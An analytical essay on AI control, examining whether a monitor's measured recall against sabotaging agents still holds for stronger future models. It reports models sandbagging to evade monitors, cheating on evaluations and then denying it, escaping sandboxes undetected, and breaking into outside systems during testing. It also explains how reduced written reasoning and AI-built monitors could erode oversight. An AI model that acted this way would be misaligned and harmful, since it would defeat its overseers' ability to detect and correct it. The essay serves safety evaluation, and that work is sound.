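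- *The adversary.* Testers should develop at least one adversary in the new domain, with about as much effort as they spent in the old one. An imported adversary is still worth running, because a high miss rate would reveal a weakness cheaply. If the monitor catches nearly everything it does, the testers still have to find out whether an adversary with practice in that domain would do better.

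## What can tests on today's models show about stronger ones?

A company can stage attacks in a new domain before moving its monitor there, but it can't do the same for a model that nobody has trained yet. Safety claims often extend to such models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from two Claude models was very low and that its assessment also covered future models within a stated scope.

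Three things can change between the model in the test and its successor. The agent may get better at hiding. It may need less written reasoning, so that some of the evidence never exists as text. The company will probably upgrade the monitor too, which may push recall back up. A rough formula keeps these apart:

recall ≈ *e* × *d*

A monitor's recall is *e* × *d*, where *e* is the share of harmful transcripts that contain enough evidence for an ideal monitor to recognise the harm, and *d* is the share of those that the actual monitor flags. Better hiding can lower both, unwritten reasoning lowers *e*, and a better monitor can raise only *d*. To use invented figures, if *e* is 95% and *d* is 90% today, recall is about 86%. If a stronger model left enough evidence in only 60% of its attacks and *d* stayed at 90%, recall would fall to 54%, and even a perfect monitor would reach only 60%. The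 drop would be smaller for harms that are obvious from the agent's actions.

### Giving today's model extra help

Testers can give a current model help that a stronger one wouldn't need, such as a plan of attack, and treat the help as a substitute for skill. If the monitor still catches nearly everything, they conclude that it will also work on the stronger model. This assumes that the help improves the same abilities in which the stronger model is better, and by at least as much.

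The test most generous to the attacker puts a person in the model's place. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic in the role of an AI model, and who disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that this would be very hard for current models. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

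That conclusion depends on models having to write out their reasoning. Current models do much of their planning in text that a monitor can read. As they become able to plan more without writing, as people do, monitors will see less of that planning. Models are still far from doing this for a plan that takes weeks, since GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning extends to mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Giving a weaker model extra help is a poor way to reproduce this change, because even with a ready-made plan, the model has to write out whatever it needs to adapt the plan to its surroundings, and the monitor may catch it there.

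Testers could calibrate the method on past models by measuring how much help an older model needs to evade a monitor as often as its successor does without help. OpenAI's sandbagging test suggests that the older model can need a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both had explicit instructions to avoid detection, and a specialised monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate underperformance but less than 11% of Astra's. A tester who assumed that the instructions made up for Sol's lesser skill would have wrongly expected the monitor to catch nearly all of Astra's too.

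### Extending a curve

Testers can also pair agents and monitors of different strengths, plot the miss rate against the gap in ability, and extend the curve to gaps they can't test yet. Suppose they measure ability in model generations and run 100 independent attacks at each of three gaps. The numbers below are invented. On the steep curve, the odds of a miss (misses divided by catches) triple with each step.

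| Agent's ability minus monitor's | Measured miss rate | Straight line | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| −1 | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 0 | 8% | 7.5% | 8% |
| +1 | not tested | 11% | 21% |
| +2 | not tested | 14.5% | 44% |

Both curves fit every measurement to within about one miss in 100, but at a gap of +2 the straight line predicts recall of about 86% and the steep curve 56%. To have a good chance of telling the curves apart, the testers would need about 2,000 attacks at one of the measured gaps, but only about 100 at a gap of +1.

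Testers may be able to reproduce that gap today by pairing their strongest agent with an older monitor. But the results would apply to future models only if the monitor's miss rate depended on the gap alone. That assumption fails because how much an agent can work out without writing depends on the agent, not the monitor. A future agent could leave much less written evidence than a current one, so a future monitor could miss more even if the gap were the same.

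Ranking models on a single scale of ability may also put them in the wrong order. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests of five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five cheated, but the stronger ones didn't cheat more often, and AISI attributed the differences mainly to how developers had trained the models. AISI's sandbox tests are more relevant here because they reflect how well models avoid detection, not just how often they misbehave. 凤凰网科技 reports that the newest model in those tests, code-named DERWENT, escaped without an alert in 32% of its attempts. That is more than earlier models but less than the 45% for Claude Mythos 5.2, a drop that extrapolating from successive releases would not have predicted.

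### Setting a level at which the old figure lapses

A company can decide in advance when to stop using a recall figure measured on an earlier model, instead of predicting recall on a new one. It picks abilities that recall seems to depend on, such as a model's control over its reasoning, and sets a limit for each. If a new model exceeds any limit, the company stops using the old figure. This assumes that the company has picked the right abilities and can measure them, and that recall stays roughly the same as long as a model is within the limits.

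A crude rule of this kind would have worked in 2026. A company could have decided to discard its recall figure whenever a new model's controllability score was more than double the tested model's. At matched lengths of reasoning, OpenAI's scores rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra, so the rule would have applied both times without any forecast.

A score above the limit is a good reason to discard a recall figure. But OpenAI's production monitor missed Sol's sandbagging despite Sol's low score, so a score within the limit is only a weak reason to keep the figure.

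Somebody also has to notice when a model exceeds the limit, which may take judgement. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The reviewers had access to extensive non-public data, which most outsiders would not have.

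Redwood Research has proposed reports, verified by outside evaluators, on how long a chain of reasoning each company's model architectures allow without readable text. The reports would cover both released models and internal prototypes, if they were at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. They could give warning of a new architecture before anyone relied on a monitor for models that use it. They probably wouldn't have given warning of Astra's greater control over its reasoning, since OpenAI was quite confident that architecture wasn't the cause.

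### Retesting every model

The most cautious approach is to repeat the test on every new model before anyone uses it, rather than forecast from older models. This removes most of the gap between the tested model and the deployed one, if testers can finish a thorough test before the model is in a position to do harm.

Thorough tests take time, and new models can arrive within months. Griffin and colleagues worked for several weeks before they found any good way past one monitor, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of development and soaring computing costs were already straining evaluators. A company could cheaply reuse the adversaries it developed for the previous model, but a low miss rate against them would be weak evidence of what the new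 model could do with its own methods.

The monitor also has to be tested before the model is used internally. Инк reports that AISI's leaders wrote in a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and that some may never be released. The tests themselves can be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during pre-release safety testing, so testers need other safeguards until they know whether the monitor works.

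Rerunning the same tasks on a newer model doesn't test it in quite the same way. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. If the new model recognises the test and behaves differently, a change in the monitor's recall could reflect that recognition rather than the model's skill. Testers therefore have to keep updating the tasks, which makes results from different generations harder to compare.

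### What the March results would have predicted

The rise in controllability during 2026 is a useful check on these methods because researchers could have extrapolated from published evidence. A careful reader of the March study would have expected models to remain bad at controlling their reasoning, because scores were low and developers were increasing both reinforcement learning and the length of reasoning, which lowered them further.

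One of the researchers reached a similar conclusion in the comments on *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a post about the study. The researcher hypothesized that newer models scored lower partly because they had gone through more reinforcement learning. OpenAI also warned that evaluations could overestimate safety if models ever learned to change their reasoning when they knew someone was reading it.

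GPT-5.4 Thinking, with a score of 0.3%, fitted the reassuring forecast, but Astra did not. When Astra came out in September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that it outperformed earlier models and was also better at avoiding monitoring. Reinforcement learning had been one of the reasons for optimism in March, but it increased Astra's control over its reasoning.

Even with more recent scores, the forecast depends on the assumed pattern of growth. A straight line through OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol predicts about 31% for the next model, Astra. Assuming instead that the odds of success keep growing at the same rate gives about 68%. Astra's score was closer to the higher forecast, but two scores were not enough to justify choosing that forecast beforehand.

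AISI's researchers did better by asking what could go wrong. In May, they judged that the foundations of monitoring were likely to erode, and the December results from Taylor and colleagues confirmed this. A forecast of "likely to erode" is easier to get right than a number, but a company deciding whether to retest its monitor would still have found it more useful than the downward trend in the March data.

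### Does upgrading the monitor restore recall?

A company that trains a stronger agent can usually build a stronger monitor from the same model, and there is some evidence that this helps. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that when the monitor is weaker than the agent, giving the monitor more computing time makes it more accurate, and the gain is larger if it can read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helps. A company can therefore improve recall somewhat without waiting for a better monitor. But these gains depend partly on what the agent writes, so they may shrink as it writes less.

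Switching to a stronger monitor can help, but isn't guaranteed to help against every adversary. On software tasks, Griffin and colleagues' GPT-5.4 monitor caught nearly all of one adversary's attacks, while their weaker Qwen monitor missed more than a third. On the rewritten infrastructure transcripts, however, GPT-5.4 did no better than Qwen.

A direct answer would require upgrading the agent and monitor together over several generations while keeping the effort put into the adversary constant, and neither study did this. Basing both upgrades on the same model could even create a weakness, because the agent may be able to predict what a near-copy of itself will overlook. Taylor, who led AISI's work on oversight, wants more research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail at the same time for the same reasons.

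Another problem is that AI systems may help build the monitors. In a *scheming inability* argument, a model is considered safe because it isn't capable enough to scheme successfully. Google DeepMind's version assumed that its AI systems would face oversight at least as strong as human employees do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that this oversight may change over time. If AI systems help write the monitors and logging systems used to oversee later AI, an untrustworthy system could weaken the oversight of its successors.

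EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a race between evading monitors and building better ones. More advanced AI is better at both, but people get its help only while they can still catch and correct uncooperative behaviour. If they fall behind, they lose the help they need to catch up. On this view, an upgraded monitor is most likely to restore recall if the company built it while the previous generation of monitoring still worked, which is another reason not to rely on an old recall figure for long.

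### How outside assessors treat the problem

In AISI's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues looked beyond current models. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. They rated each by how badly it would damage oversight and how likely it was to become that serious before AI fully automates AI research. "Likely" meant a 55% to 75% chance, and the highest severity meant serious damage with no clear fallback. They deliberately left systems far beyond human ability out of the ratings.

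The experts disagreed about some of the questions that matter most for a forecast, including whether new architectures that reason internally will replace models that reason in text, and whether monitoring actions, together with measures such as blocking suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. Extrapolating from current models can't settle whether companies will adopt a different kind of model.

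Taylor, Heitmann and their co-authors therefore asked developers to state which properties their safety claims rely on, keep measuring those properties, and project how long they will last, so that the claims don't "silently expire". This proposal combines a limit on component abilities with a forecast. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of the relevant properties. Developers have begun to report such losses. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors.

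Anthropic's August risk report relies partly on monitoring of internal use to argue that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in October for METR, an outside organization, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarized METR as doubting the report's methodology but agreeing that risk was low.

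Reviewers with this kind of access can check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't try a better adversary on its monitor or test the next model. The review therefore gives an outside opinion on Anthropic's argument but doesn't measure recall again. METR expected future reviews to have different terms.

In a letter to the prime minister, AISI said it had found no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would keep stronger systems under control, Инк reports. It also said it didn't know when or how much AI development would accelerate. The institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring within weeks.

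### Relying on a figure that expires

Recall is still worth using because monitoring works reasonably well now. In a personal comment on the May report, Taylor wrote that AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, for example because their reasoning reveals it or because they admit it. AISI still considered monitoring useful in December, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. A company that ignored its recall figures would lose some of its best information about agents already in use.

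The figure should then expire when a new model arrives. In OpenAI's sandbagging test, recall fell so far from Sol to Astra that no reasonable safety margin on the Sol result would have covered the drop. A fixed expiry date is also useful, because even an unchanged model may get new tools and longer tasks, or find a description of its monitor online.

When the stakes are highest, the objection is that nobody may know a measured miss rate no longer applies until the monitor misses something. Suppose a company has measured a miss rate of 5% and is 90% sure that it still applies, but the true rate would be 90% if it didn't. The expected miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90%, or 13.5%. Two thirds of that comes from the chance that the measured rate no longer applies, so measuring the 5% more precisely would barely reduce the risk.

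Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can supply the 90% with much confidence. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to bound the risk even over a few months, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes further and expects that, in the cases that matter most, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring will soon have little value, if it has any now.

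The objection is strongest for harm that a company can't undo. If an agent damages a test database, staff can restore it, learn from the miss and retest the monitor, but they can't recover weights that the agent has copied to an outside server. For such harm, a company should limit what the agent can reach, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a monitor's recall. AISI combines monitoring with restricted permissions, isolated environments and human supervision, according to Thanh Niên's *Các bài kiểm tra an toàn AI Agent*. Those safeguards can fail too, and agents have already escaped from sandboxes, but a stronger model would have to get past several of them rather than one monitor last tested on its predecessor.
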